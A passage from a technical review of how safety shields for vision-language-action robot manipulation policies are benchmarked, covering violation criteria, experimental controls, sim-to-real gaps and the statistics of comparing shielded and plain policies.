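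The general request made almost no difference. The specific precaution reduced unsafe successes only because the robot succeeded less often, and 73% of the remaining successes were unsafe. Huang, Huynh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a GR00T policy a long list of safety instructions. The policy's success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of episodes with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. One likely reason is that these instructions are very unlike the short commands the policies were trained on.

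Peng and colleagues tested this by also including the safety rule in the instruction during fine-tuning. On the jar tasks, a rule in plain English raised the share of engaged episodes without a violation by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies, but on tasks with stacked objects, it lowered that share for two of the three.

### Ordinary tasks under different criteria

*SafeVLA-Bench* adds safety scores to existing LIBERO and RoboCasa365 tasks without changing them. It checks eight kinds of violation:

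- excessive force between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, or in any other monitored contact (above 200 newtons)
- a bystander object that moves more than 5 mm
- a held object that tilts more than 15 degrees in transit or slips more than 2 cm
- excessive torque in a joint
- contact between parts of the arm

A limit applies only where it makes sense. The tilt limit, for example, doesn't apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack.

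On LIBERO, 15 of 18 policies completed more than 90% of their episodes, but 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe. Nine policies were tested on 18 single-skill kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, and 38–56% of their successful episodes were unsafe. The policy with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 81.9%, ranked sixth for safety.

These kitchen results look much worse than those of SafeManip, which found violations in an average of 12% of episodes on single-skill kitchen tasks. For the same five policies, the rates in *SafeVLA-Bench* average 52%. Much of the difference probably comes from the criteria. SafeManip allows forbidden contact for up to 20 steps, or one second, and has no general limit on force, whereas *SafeVLA-Bench* counts a single step above 200 newtons as a violation.

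The share of successes counted as unsafe depends heavily on the force limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* rescored the same kitchen episodes under different limits and found that 71% of successes were unsafe at 100 newtons, 46% at 200 and 26% at 500. The ranking of policies was more stable. Moderate changes to the limits altered at least one score in 57 comparisons, but the best policy stayed the same in 39 of them. A violation rate therefore means little without its thresholds, but comparing two systems under the same thresholds is more dependable.

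The scores can also guide training. The developers collected 607 pairs of successful π0.5 episodes. Both episodes in a pair started from the same scene, but only one was safe, and the developers trained the policy to prefer that one. On one LIBERO suite, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### Safety as part of success

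*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an episode as a success only if it is also safe. Its 75 tasks are divided into five suites, which cover grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on the table, avoiding a hand that holds an object in mid-air, and refusing dangerous instructions. Each suite has three levels of difficulty with five tasks each. In both avoidance suites, the obstacle moves at the middle level and is an unfamiliar object at the hardest level. The simulator checks the safety constraints at every time step.

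The benchmark comes with 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A person marks a few key gripper positions, which takes 1.8 minutes per task, and a motion planner generates many paths through them. The demonstrations leave out the hardest level and all the refusal tasks, so these test how well a policy handles new situations. Cui and colleagues tested eight VLA policies and report that more varied training data led to safer motion, but that the policies still had trouble completing the tasks.

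When a benchmark counts only safe completions as successes, a policy can't top the ranking by being reckless. But a failure could mean either that the robot never finished the task or that it finished after hitting someone's hand. Developers who want to add a shield need to know which, because a shield can prevent the collision but can't teach the robot the task.

### Does a safe solution exist?

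If a task has no safe solution, a robot with a perfect shield will always fail it. Peng and colleagues' demonstrations include 40 safe completions of each of their 200 tasks, which is direct evidence that every task can be completed safely. *SafeStage* also confirms that each of its tasks has at least one safe solution.

The tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench* come from benchmarks that weren't designed to test safety. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a safety limit. Either the task can't be done within the limits, or all the policies share a flaw. The results fit both explanations, but a demonstration that completed the task within the limits would rule out the first.

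### Comparing automatic verdicts with human ones

A program labels each simulated episode safe or unsafe, and its labels can be wrong. To test its program, *SafeStage* had people judge videos of 240 episodes without seeing the labels. People agreed with 95.81% of the program's unsafe labels, and the program flagged 98.77% of the episodes that people judged unsafe. These percentages correspond to 160 episodes that both labeled unsafe, seven that only the program did and two that only the people did. The program was therefore slightly too strict, although people can miss a brief touch on video.

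Huang, Huynh and colleagues report that a reviewer agreed with all 100 verdicts, but this is weaker evidence because the reviewer could see each verdict before judging it. The recordings also showed human demonstrations rather than policies, and only 19 of the verdicts were "safe", so the audit provides little evidence about missed violations. The difference in violation rates is more convincing. In the kitchens, the program found violations in 0.73% of checks on human demonstrations and 6.6% of checks on policies. A program that produced mostly false alarms would probably have flagged both at similar rates.

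In both audits, people judged whether the robot had broken a given rule. Their agreement with the program shows that it applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules cover everything that could cause harm.

### Simulated contact and real violations

A simulator can report the force of every contact, but the values aren't always realistic. *SafeVLA-Bench* warns that its simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short impacts, so the peak force depends partly on the software. Its 200-newton limit is also a stand-in, because it comes from a specification for contact between robots and people, and the simulated scenes contain no people.

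Peng and colleagues compared simulation with a physical Franka arm in 12 matched combinations of policy and task setting, running 30 episodes of each in simulation and 30 on the arm. The simulated and physical rates were closely correlated for task success (0.91) and safe success (0.88), but not for violations (0.09). The scenes matched only approximately, and safety was assessed by a program in simulation but by the operator on the physical arm. The weak correlation for violations is still a reason for caution about shield studies, since their main finding is often a fall in simulated violations.

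### How serious a violation is

Contacts of 201 and 500 newtons count the same under most of these scores. *SafeVLA-Bench* adds a severity index that runs from 0 at the limit to 1 at a severe level, usually twice the limit. For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. Each episode receives the score of its worst violation.

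Policies can rank differently by severity than by frequency. On the kitchen tasks, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of the nine policies, at 12.3% of episodes, but the highest average severity. It completed only a third of its episodes, so it had few successes that could be unsafe. The severity index also includes its failures.

The index measures how far a robot exceeded a limit, not how much harm it did. A carton that shifts by 10 mm scores 1, while a blow of 390 newtons scores 0.95, whatever it hits. The index also does not count repetition, so ten hard knocks score the same as one.

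## Experimental controls for comparing shielded and plain policies

Adding a shield to a policy usually changes several things at once. The robot may stop more often, move more slowly or use a depth camera that the plain policy lacks, and any of these could reduce violations. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shield cut the share of episodes with a violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. To attribute a drop like this to the shield's rule, researchers need a separate control for each alternative explanation.

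| What else could explain the gain | Control | Studies that ran it | Studies that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot acted less | Refuse or alter actions at random, as often as the shield does | Shan and colleagues; Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues; Agarwal |
| The robot was slower | Slow the plain policy to the same speed, and lengthen the time limit | None of the cases above | Beaudin and colleagues; Römer and colleagues |
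| The shield had better information | Use the same source of object positions, and report oracle results apart | Agarwal | English and colleagues |
| Training would have done as well | Test fine-tuning and shielding separately and together | Wang and colleagues; Huang, Chang and colleagues (one task) | Agarwal; Zou and colleagues (three of the four combinations) |
| The rival method was handicapped | Match the robot's modelled shape and the tuning effort | Shan and colleagues (tuning) | Agarwal (for OSCBF) |
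| Test conditions changed between runs | Start every version from the same scenes | Agarwal; Shan and colleagues | English and colleagues |

### Stopping, slowing and running out of time

A shield can prevent accidents just by making the robot do less. For a gate, researchers can measure this effect by rejecting at random at the same rate as the gate. The effect was small for Safe-Guard.

Random rejection is not a suitable control for a filter, because a filter alters commands instead of refusing them. A comparable control would be to record the corrections from one shielded episode and apply them at random moments in another. The amount of interference would then be the same, but its timing would be unrelated to the hazard. None of the barrier-filter studies in earlier sections reports such a test.

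Agarwal ran a related control with stationary hazards, moving the protective ellipsoid away from the object it was meant to cover. The filter kept 92.0% of its reduction in collisions when the ellipsoid was 25 mm out of place and 72.6% at 50 mm, so its benefit depends on where the ellipsoid is, as it should. But an ellipsoid shifted by 50 mm may still cover much of the object. Moving it to the far side of the table would show how much protection comes from having a forbidden region anywhere.

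Speed needs a separate control. In the physical test of X-Safe, successful runs took 97 seconds on average with the shield and 54 without it. To match the shielded policy's pace, an experimenter could multiply the plain policy's motion commands by 54/97, or about 0.56. The slowed arm would probably still hit the cylinder, which stood in its path. The control matters more when the hazard is moving, because a slower arm gives the object time to leave. It also matters if the study measures contact force. PACS acts only by changing the arm's speed, so a suitable control would insert pauses of the same length at random moments.

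The slowed policy also needs about 1.8 times as long to finish. Under the original time limit, it would complete fewer tasks, and it might avoid some collisions only because the episode ended before it reached the obstacle. Giving every version a longer limit removes this problem and also distinguishes slow robots from stuck ones. With RAIL, for example, the diffusion policy's success on the can task fell by ten points while its episodes nearly doubled in length. If extra time restored the lost points, delay would explain the drop; if not, the shield would be leaving the arm in places from which the policy can't continue.

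### What the shield knows

A shield may use information that the policy doesn't have. X-Safe, for instance, needs the position and size of every object, even if the policy it protects works from camera images. Some of the gain from such a shield could come from this extra information rather than from the shield's rule. A direct test would be to retrain the plain policy with the same object positions as an extra input. When two shields are compared, both should get object positions from the same source. The comparison of AEGIS with the decoder by English and colleagues didn't ensure this.

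Results with oracle perception are still useful if a study lists them separately, as Agarwal does, because they show how much perception errors reduce protection. They don't necessarily give an upper limit on task success. Agarwal's robot arm completed slightly more tasks with the hazard's estimated shape than with its exact shape, although it also had slightly more collisions.

It also helps to check which inputs a learned monitor's verdict depends on. Shan and colleagues tested this by giving Safe-Guard a wrong input at test time. Replacing the proposed action chunk with one from another example lowered balanced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, while replacing the robot's state lowered it by 15.6 points and replacing the predicted frames by 10.9. If accuracy had not fallen when the action chunk was replaced, Safe-Guard would have been judging how dangerous the scene looked rather than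 what the robot was about to do.

### CarryOn and the four combinations

CarryOn is a household-assistance system built around an unchanged VLA policy. Its shield uses colour and depth images to separate the target and destination from the obstacles. It then predicts where the next five actions will take the gripper and anything it holds. The robot executes only the actions before the first one predicted to bring the gripper or its load within 6.67 cm of an obstacle. If that is the first of the five, the arm instead moves up and away from the obstacle for three steps.

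Wang and colleagues tested the shield on LIBERO-Safety's two avoidance suites, one with obstacles on the table and one with a hand holding an object in mid-air. They ran the original π0.5 and a version fine-tuned on the benchmark's collision-free demonstrations, each with and without the shield. They also tested the shield on two other VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and VLAct. Each row of the table covers 900 episodes, and the last column is 100% minus the other two.

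| | Violation | Safe success | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 71.1% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Original π0.5 with shield | 22.7% | 14.6% | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuned π0.5 | 52.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Fine-tuned π0.5 with shield | 6.1% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 6.9% | 31.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with shield | 17.2% | 14.8% | 68.0% |
| VLAct | 69.3% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| VLAct with shield | 26.1% | 13.9% | 60.0% |

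Fine-tuning alone lowered π0.5's violation rate by 18.5 percentage points, the shield alone by 48.4, and both together by 65.0. The combined effect is almost the sum of the two separate effects, so the shield mostly prevented violations that fine-tuning did not. An experiment with only the original policy couldn't have shown this, because a better-trained policy might have left few violations for the shield to prevent.

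Without the shield, fine-tuning raised safe success by 18.6 points. Adding the shield to the fine-tuned policy raised it by only another 0.3 points. Nearly all the violations the shield prevented in that policy became safe failures. With the other two policies, the shield reduced violations by 43 to 44 points and raised safe success by 8 to 10.

Because safe failures became so common, a random-rejection control would be especially useful in this experiment. A version that retreated equally often, but at random, would show how much of the fall in violations came from retreating alone. Wang and colleagues report neither this control nor an intervention rate.

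Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations can also teach a policy the tasks themselves, as it did in ManiGuard, so the effect of the safe behavior in the demonstrations is unclear. Isolating that effect requires a second policy, fine-tuned on the same number of demonstrations without obstacles. Huang, Chang and colleagues included such a policy in their tests of InteR-VLA.

On a physical arm, Wang and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations. They put an obstacle in the way of a policy that had been trained to move a carrot without obstacles. The policy completed all 20 runs without contact when it had the shield, and none of 20 when it didn't. Chance can't explain that difference, but the test doesn't show whether a policy trained with obstacles would have needed the shield.

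Testing combinations can also reveal side effects. Agarwal made π0.5 faster by removing unused input slots and halving the number of passes that refine each action chunk. In the test where the hazard moved 300 mm, this change significantly lowered the shielded policy's task success, by 4.17 points, and its safe success, by 3.53 points, but had no significant effect on either rate without the shield. A developer who tested only the plain policy might have concluded that the faster version was just as good. These results don't prove that the change hurts the shielded policy more, which would require directly testing the difference between the two effects.

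### Checking the baseline

The plain policy's results need checking too. Cui and colleagues, who built LIBERO-Safety, reported much better results for their fine-tuned π0.5 than Wang and colleagues measured, although Wang's team say they used the officially released version.

| Fine-tuned π0.5, no shield | Cui and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success, tabletop obstacles, easiest level | 58.0% | 17.3% |
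| Violations, same level | 2.7% | 69.3% |
| Safe success, held object, hardest level | 51.3% | 14.7% |
| Violations, same level | 10.0% | 80.7% |

Cui and colleagues' violation figures cover only collisions, which may explain part of the difference in those rows. But both groups define safe success as completing the task without any violation, so a difference in definition doesn't explain the gap in safe success, and its cause is unclear.

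The comparisons within *CarryOn* are still meaningful if all its versions ran in the same set-up. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a shield can't prevent many violations if the policy commits them in only 2.7% of episodes. The discrepancy is also a reason to rerun the plain policy instead of copying its published score. If a rerun differs this much from the original, researchers should find the cause before measuring the effect of a shield.

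A rival shield can be handicapped in less obvious ways. In Agarwal's benchmark, OSCBF left the fingertips unguarded and also ran with its published settings untuned. He therefore treats its result as a reference point for practical performance, not as a controlled test of the method. He did make the comparison with AEGIS more even by replacing its vision-language model with the one his own filter uses. Shan and colleagues equalised tuning effort by trying 24 configurations each of Safe-Guard and its two strongest rivals. Without such a limit, researchers usually tune their own method the most.

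On physical robots, conditions can also change without anyone noticing. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting layouts. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same layouts. If the plain policy had run before the move and the shielded one after it, the failures would have looked like an effect of the shield.

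They recommend alternating between policies within one session, starting each policy from the same layouts, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. Some layouts are much harder than others. Two of their shirt-folding policies always succeeded from three of the five layouts and mostly failed from another. It is harder to keep the evaluator from knowing which policy is running when one has a shield, since a sudden retreat can reveal it. Written criteria for success help, preferably from someone other than the evaluator. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one called it a success.

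### Scenes without a hazard

A test in which every scene contains a hazard can't show how the shield affects performance when there is no hazard. In hazard-free scenes, every intervention is a false alarm, and any drop in task success brings no safety benefit. Shan and colleagues counted false alarms in 60 such runs with Safe-Guard. Zou and colleagues also tested VLA-Stem without obstacles. *CarryOn* has no hazard-free test of its shield.

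Whether a shield is worth having can depend on how much it lowers safe success when no hazard is present. Suppose a shield raises safe success by 20 percentage points when a hazard is present and lowers it by one point otherwise. If p is the share of jobs with a hazard, the gain equals the loss when 20p = 1 − p, so p is 1/21, or about 5%. If fewer jobs than that have a hazard, the shield would reduce the number of jobs done safely. It might still be worthwhile if the accidents it prevents are serious enough.

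Removing the hazard is also a good test of a policy trained to avoid it. Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from the tabletop scenes to check whether their fine-tuned π0.5 had merely memorised the detours in its demonstrations. The arm moved directly to its target instead of repeating the detours. They illustrate this with an example but don't report how often it happened.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

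Nearly every shield has a setting that trades safety against task success, such as the constant α in a barrier filter or the risk threshold of a gate. A test at one setting gives only one point on that trade-off curve. *CarryOn* compares its shield with an adapted version of AEGIS, and over all 900 episodes with the fine-tuned policy, AEGIS looks clearly worse. Its safe success was about the same, at 25.4%, but it had violations in 37.7% of episodes, compared with 6.1% for CarryOn's shield. The results on the hardest level of the held-object suite are less one-sided.

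| Held object, hardest level | Safe success, AEGIS | Safe success, CarryOn's shield | Violations, AEGIS | Violations, CarryOn's shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAct | 13.3% | 1.3% | 47.3% | 37.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.7% | 4.7% | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| Original π0.5 | 14.7% | 2.0% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuned π0.5 | 29.3% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 3.3% |

With all four policies, AEGIS had more safe successes and CarryOn's shield had fewer violations. This might reflect a real difference between the methods or only a more cautious setting for CarryOn's shield. Its 6.67 cm threshold is a 1.51 cm margin plus the furthest the gripper can move in five steps. This threshold could easily keep the arm out of gaps it could safely pass through. With a smaller threshold, CarryOn's shield might match AEGIS's safe successes and still have fewer violations, but Wang and colleagues report only one setting.

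To compare shields, the experimenter can run each one at perhaps five settings, from lenient to strict, and plot safe success against the violation rate. The curve runs from the plain policy, where the shield never intervenes, to a robot that never moves and so has no violations and no successes. If one shield has higher safe success at every violation rate, it is the better choice for that test. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many violations the user can accept. The experimenter should choose the final setting on separate episodes, because choosing the best point on the test episodes exaggerates performance.

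With a sweep, researchers can also compare shields that intervene in very different ways, such as X-Safe and RAIL. If they match the shields on violation rate rather than intervention rate, they do not have to decide what counts as one intervention.

### Which episodes count, and who scores them

The results should include episodes in which the shield fails to start because its detector finds no hazard, or stops working because no command satisfies its constraints. Suppose a shield doesn't start in 20 of 100 episodes, and 12 of those end in a collision, compared with 8 of the other 80. The collision rate is 20%, but leaving out the inactive episodes would lower it to 10%. Medical researchers follow the same principle when they count patients who were assigned a drug but didn't take it.

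Agarwal includes the inactive episodes in all his rates, so a collision counts against the shield even if his program found no solution. Nakamura and colleagues' spill counts exclude runs in which the robot never grasped the bag, so they would not show whether a filter prevented grasps.

The program that scores harm should also be independent of the shield. If both use the same wrong estimate of a glass's position, the shield will let the arm hit the glass and the scorer will record a safe episode. The studies of PACS and of Brunke and colleagues' semantic filter have a milder form of this problem, because they count breaches of the rule that the shield enforces. Agarwal avoids the problem by scoring harm from the simulator's records instead of his filter's estimates.

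*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests general-purpose models in conversation and as robot controllers, takes a similar approach. For each robot task, a hand-written program checks whether the simulated world entered an unsafe state at any point, regardless of what the model reported. A language model judges the written answers. To check its verdicts, the developer labelled 50 of the 12,658 answers without seeing them, and agreed with the model on 48. A study that uses a language model as both the gate and the judge of harm would need such a check even more, because the model could miss the same harms in both roles.

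### A complete design for one task

Suppose a robot has to move a mug to a tray while a glass stands near its path. The shield is a gate that checks each action chunk and makes the arm retreat when it rejects one. The developers train two policies from the same starting network, with 200 demonstrations each. The ordinary policy learns from demonstrations with no obstacle, and the careful policy learns from ones in which the arm steers around a glass. The experiment compares eight versions of the system.

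| Version | What runs | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary policy | | |
| Shielded | Ordinary policy with the shield | Plain | The shield's total effect |
| Random | Ordinary policy with equally frequent random refusals and the same retreat | Shielded | The value of refusing the right chunks |
| Slowed | Ordinary policy at the shielded version's average speed | Shielded | The shield's effect beyond slower motion |
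| Careful | Careful policy | Plain | The effect of avoidance training |
| Careful and shielded | Careful policy with the shield | Careful | What the shield adds after training |
| Exact positions | Ordinary policy with the shield and measured object positions | Shielded | The cost of perception errors |
| Rival | Ordinary policy with another shield | Shielded | The difference between the two shields |

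The comparison shield gets the same cameras, the same model of the robot's shape and the same number of tuning attempts. All eight versions start from the same layouts, in alternating order, and some of the layouts have no glass. The time limit is long enough for the slowed policy to finish. A sensor on the glass, which the shield has no access to, records any contact or movement. The results include every episode.

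The developers run the shielded versions at five thresholds. At each threshold, they match the rate of random refusals to the refusal rate measured for the shielded versions. They choose the threshold for the main comparison beforehand, using separate layouts.

The next table shows three possible results of this experiment, with invented numbers. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of episodes with a violation and the second is the percentage of safe successes, both in scenes with a glass.

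| | Plain | Shielded | Random | Slowed | Careful | Careful and shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shield refuses the right chunks | 40 / 45 | 12 / 65 | 37 / 44 | 38 / 45 | 28 / 55 | 7 / 70 |
| The shield mostly stops the robot | 40 / 45 | 12 / 30 | 14 / 29 | 36 / 44 | 28 / 55 | 9 / 36 |
| Training does as well | 40 / 45 | 12 / 65 | 37 / 44 | 38 / 45 | 10 / 68 | 9 / 68 |

If the shield refuses the right chunks, it greatly reduces violations, while random refusals and slower motion barely reduce them. The shield also improves the careful policy, so the developers have good reason to use the two together. They should still check the layouts without a glass, where the shielded policy should succeed about as often as the plain one.

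If the shield mostly stops the robot, its violation rate looks as good as an effective shield's, but refusing actions at random would give nearly the same rate, and safe success falls below that of the plain policy. The trade-off curve would show whether a more lenient threshold helps. If it doesn't, the developers need a better detector or a retreat from which the policy can continue.

If training does as well as the shield, the shield helps the ordinary policy but adds almost nothing to the careful one. The developers might then leave the shield out to save computation. They should first repeat the comparison with an object that wasn't in the demonstrations, because the policies that Huang, Chang and colleagues trained on varied routes hit unfamiliar obstacles more often without a filter.

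## Sample sizes and statistical tests

Even a comparison with the right controls can mislead if it has too few episodes. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that robotics papers typically rely on 20 to 30 physical trials per policy because each trial takes time and labour. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for multi-fingered hands and found trial counts in only 70 of the papers.

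### What a small trial can show

A rate measured in n episodes is an estimate of the true rate. If the measured rate is p, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of p. For a given n, it is widest when p is 50%.

This formula fails when a robot has no collisions, because the interval then has zero width. If the true collision rate is r, the chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 14% and n = 20, that chance is about 5%, so 20 episodes without a collision rule out only rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

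| Episodes | Widest 95% interval | Highest true rate that zero events leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±25 points | 17% |
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |

In the physical test of CarryOn, the shielded arm completed all 20 runs without contact. An arm that hits the obstacle in one run out of seven on average would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without contact.

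Comparing two versions takes more episodes than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. The next table shows roughly how many independent episodes each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True collision rate, plain | True collision rate, shielded | Episodes per version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 30% | 20% | 290 |
| 25% | 20% | 1,100 |
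| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

Halving the difference requires roughly four times as many episodes. A study with 20 episodes per version can therefore detect only very large effects.

In a pancake-flipping example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). They still estimate an 11% probability that the second policy is better. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, it would be clear that the first policy is better, so readers need the number of trials as well as the percentages.

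### Fisher's exact test on 16 episodes

In Agarwal's physical trials, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur if the filter had no effect and the 14 contacts fell at random among the 32 episodes. This would happen about 1.1% of the time (p = 0.011), which is fairly strong evidence that the filter reduced contact.

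The arm completed the task in 11 of 16 episodes with the filter and 13 of 16 without it. The p-value for this difference is about 0.69, because every split of the 24 successes except 12 to 12 is at least as uneven. This result doesn't show that the filter preserved task success, because the trial was too small to detect a moderate loss. A 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of about 40 percentage points to a gain of about 17. Given 13 successes without the filter, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if the arm had succeeded in 6 or fewer episodes with it.

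Even the result for contact is less certain than its p-value of 0.011 implies. The test treats all 32 episodes as independent, but each version ran four episodes on each of the same four tasks. If the plain policy had almost no chance of avoiding the hazard in one task, four contacts there provide little more evidence than one. Agarwal reports the counts without a significance test.

### Pairing and McNemar's test

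Some of the variation between episodes comes from the starting layout, and an experimenter can remove much of it by running both versions from the same starting state. In simulation, both can also use the same random seed, which fixes the random numbers from which policies such as π0.5 build their actions. In their tests of policies without instructions, Jang and colleagues used the same 200 initial states and seeds for every condition, so only the instruction differed. The match is less complete with a shield, because once the shield changes a command, the cameras record a different scene and the two runs diverge.

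For paired results with a yes-or-no outcome, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two versions differ. Suppose both versions run once from each of 100 layouts, with these invented results:

| | Shielded: collision | Shielded: no collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain: collision** | 15 | 15 |
| **Plain: no collision** | 3 | 67 |

In the same 100 layouts, the plain policy collided 30 times and the shielded one 18 times. The outcome was the same in 82 layouts, so these don't favour either version. In the other 18, only the plain policy collided in 15 and only the shielded one in three. If the shield had no effect, each of these 18 layouts would be equally likely to favour either version, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would be 0.0075. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing by layout, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the same episodes.

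The same totals of 30 and 18 can give different results in McNemar's test. They could also come from 30 layouts in which only the plain policy collided and 18 in which only the shielded one did, and the p-value would then be about 0.11. Studies with paired episodes therefore need to report how often the two versions differed in each direction, as well as the two rates.

### Episodes from the same scene

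McNemar's test still assumes that the pairs are independent, which they usually aren't in simulation. Agarwal's moving-hazard benchmark has 624 episodes per condition, but these come from 13 scenes with 48 starting states each. If a glass is where the forearm normally passes, the arm will probably hit it from most of the 48 states. Running another 48 episodes in that scene would provide little information about how the robot behaves in other scenes.

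The correlation ρ between episodes in the same scene measures this effect. With m episodes per scene, n episodes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were only 0.1, Agarwal's 624 episodes would be equivalent to about 109 independent episodes, and the widest confidence interval for a rate would grow from ±4 to ±9 percentage points.

Agarwal's analysis subtracts one version's result from the other's in each pair, then averages these differences within each scene to avoid treating the episodes as independent. This leaves 13 averages for each condition of the moving benchmark and 32 for the static one.

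A paired permutation test then compares the scene averages. If the shield had no effect, swapping the labels "plain" and "shielded" in any scene would produce equally likely data. Each swap reverses the sign of that scene's difference, so the test computes the overall average difference for every combination of signs, or for a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the measured one.

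Suppose the shield changes the collision rate in five scenes by −30, −25, −20, −10 and +5 percentage points, an average of −16. The signs of these five changes can be combined in 32 ways. Four combinations give an average at least 16 points from zero. These are the measured one, the one with all signs negative, and the reverse of each. The p-value is therefore 4/32, or 0.125.

The number of scenes also sets a lower limit on the p-value. With five scenes, even a shield that helps in all of them has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With the four tasks of Agarwal's physical trial, the limit would be 0.125. A benchmark therefore needs at least six scenes for this test, and running more episodes in the same scenes doesn't lower the limit.

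Agarwal's six hazard conditions use 17 different scenes, some of which appear in several conditions. For averages over the conditions, the test swaps a repeated scene's labels in all of its conditions at once, so the scene doesn't count as several independent ones.

### Several comparisons

A study that makes many comparisons will probably find some false differences. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Agarwal uses the Holm–Bonferroni version, which limits the overall chance of a false positive just as strictly but misses fewer real effects.

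The Holm–Bonferroni procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and it stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values are 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, all three count as significant. The plain Bonferroni correction would count only the first as significant, because it compares every p-value with 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

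The correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests that the researcher includes. Agarwal applies it to the differences claimed in the same sentence. This limits the chance of a false claim in each sentence to 5%, but the chance of at least one in the whole paper is higher.

### Showing that success didn't fall

A developer usually wants to show that a shield reduces harm and leaves task success about the same. Showing that task success is about the same requires an equivalence test. The developer first decides how large a change would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a change of that size.

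Agarwal set a margin of 3 percentage points before the experiments. Two versions count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval of their difference lies between −3 and +3 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5% error rate.

If the interval for the change in task success runs from −2 to +1 points, the versions are equivalent under this definition. If it runs from −9 to −4, the shield has lowered success. An interval from −5 to +2 supports neither conclusion, because it includes both no change and a loss larger than the margin. Agarwal reports this kind of inconclusive result for his filter's average task success on the moving benchmark.

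The equivalence margin has to be chosen before the results are seen, because a researcher who has already seen an interval from −5 to +2 points could choose a margin of 6 points and declare the versions equivalent. With a 3-point margin, unpaired, independent episodes and a success rate of 60%, each version would need about 1,450 episodes to make the interval narrow enough, and even then equivalence could be shown only if the measured difference were almost exactly zero. Pairing reduces this number, but an equivalence claim from 16 or 20 physical trials isn't realistic.

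### Blind trials on physical robots

Statistical tests can't correct for an evaluator who favours one version or for a scene that changes between runs. Besides the blind, alternating runs and written success criteria described in the previous section, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who recorded the demonstrations not do the evaluation, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. The same person or group should evaluate every version.

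The robot-learning team at the Toyota Research Institute used a similar protocol in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) to compare policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team divided the physical trials into bundles, each with a single starting layout. Within a bundle, every policy ran once, in random order, so any change in lighting during the day would affect all the policies about equally. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running, and before each run matched the objects to a reference picture laid over the live camera image.

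The evaluator also answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs. It disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases and with the individual answers in 6.3%. An error rate of 2% hardly matters when collisions fall from 69% to 19%, but it could hide a difference between rates of 1% and 2%.

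The Toyota team ran 50 physical episodes and usually 200 simulated ones for each task, policy and test condition, for a total of about 1,800 physical trials. They tried to choose tasks with a success rate near 50%, because differences are hard to detect if every policy nearly always succeeds or fails. Even with 50 episodes, they found a significant difference in success on only two of five long physical tasks, though they found a significant difference in the share of steps completed on four of them.

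They corrected for comparing several policies on one task, but not for testing many tasks. With 16 independent tasks and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 56%, so their pooled results are more reliable than the result for any single task. Each of their intervals also describes only one trained network. Running more episodes with that network can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. The same concern applies to shields that are neural networks.

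### Stopping early without extra false positives

Physical trials are expensive, so experimenters are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference is significant. With an ordinary test, this produces more false positives, because each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear significant by chance. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false-positive rate to about 14%. Adding trials after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

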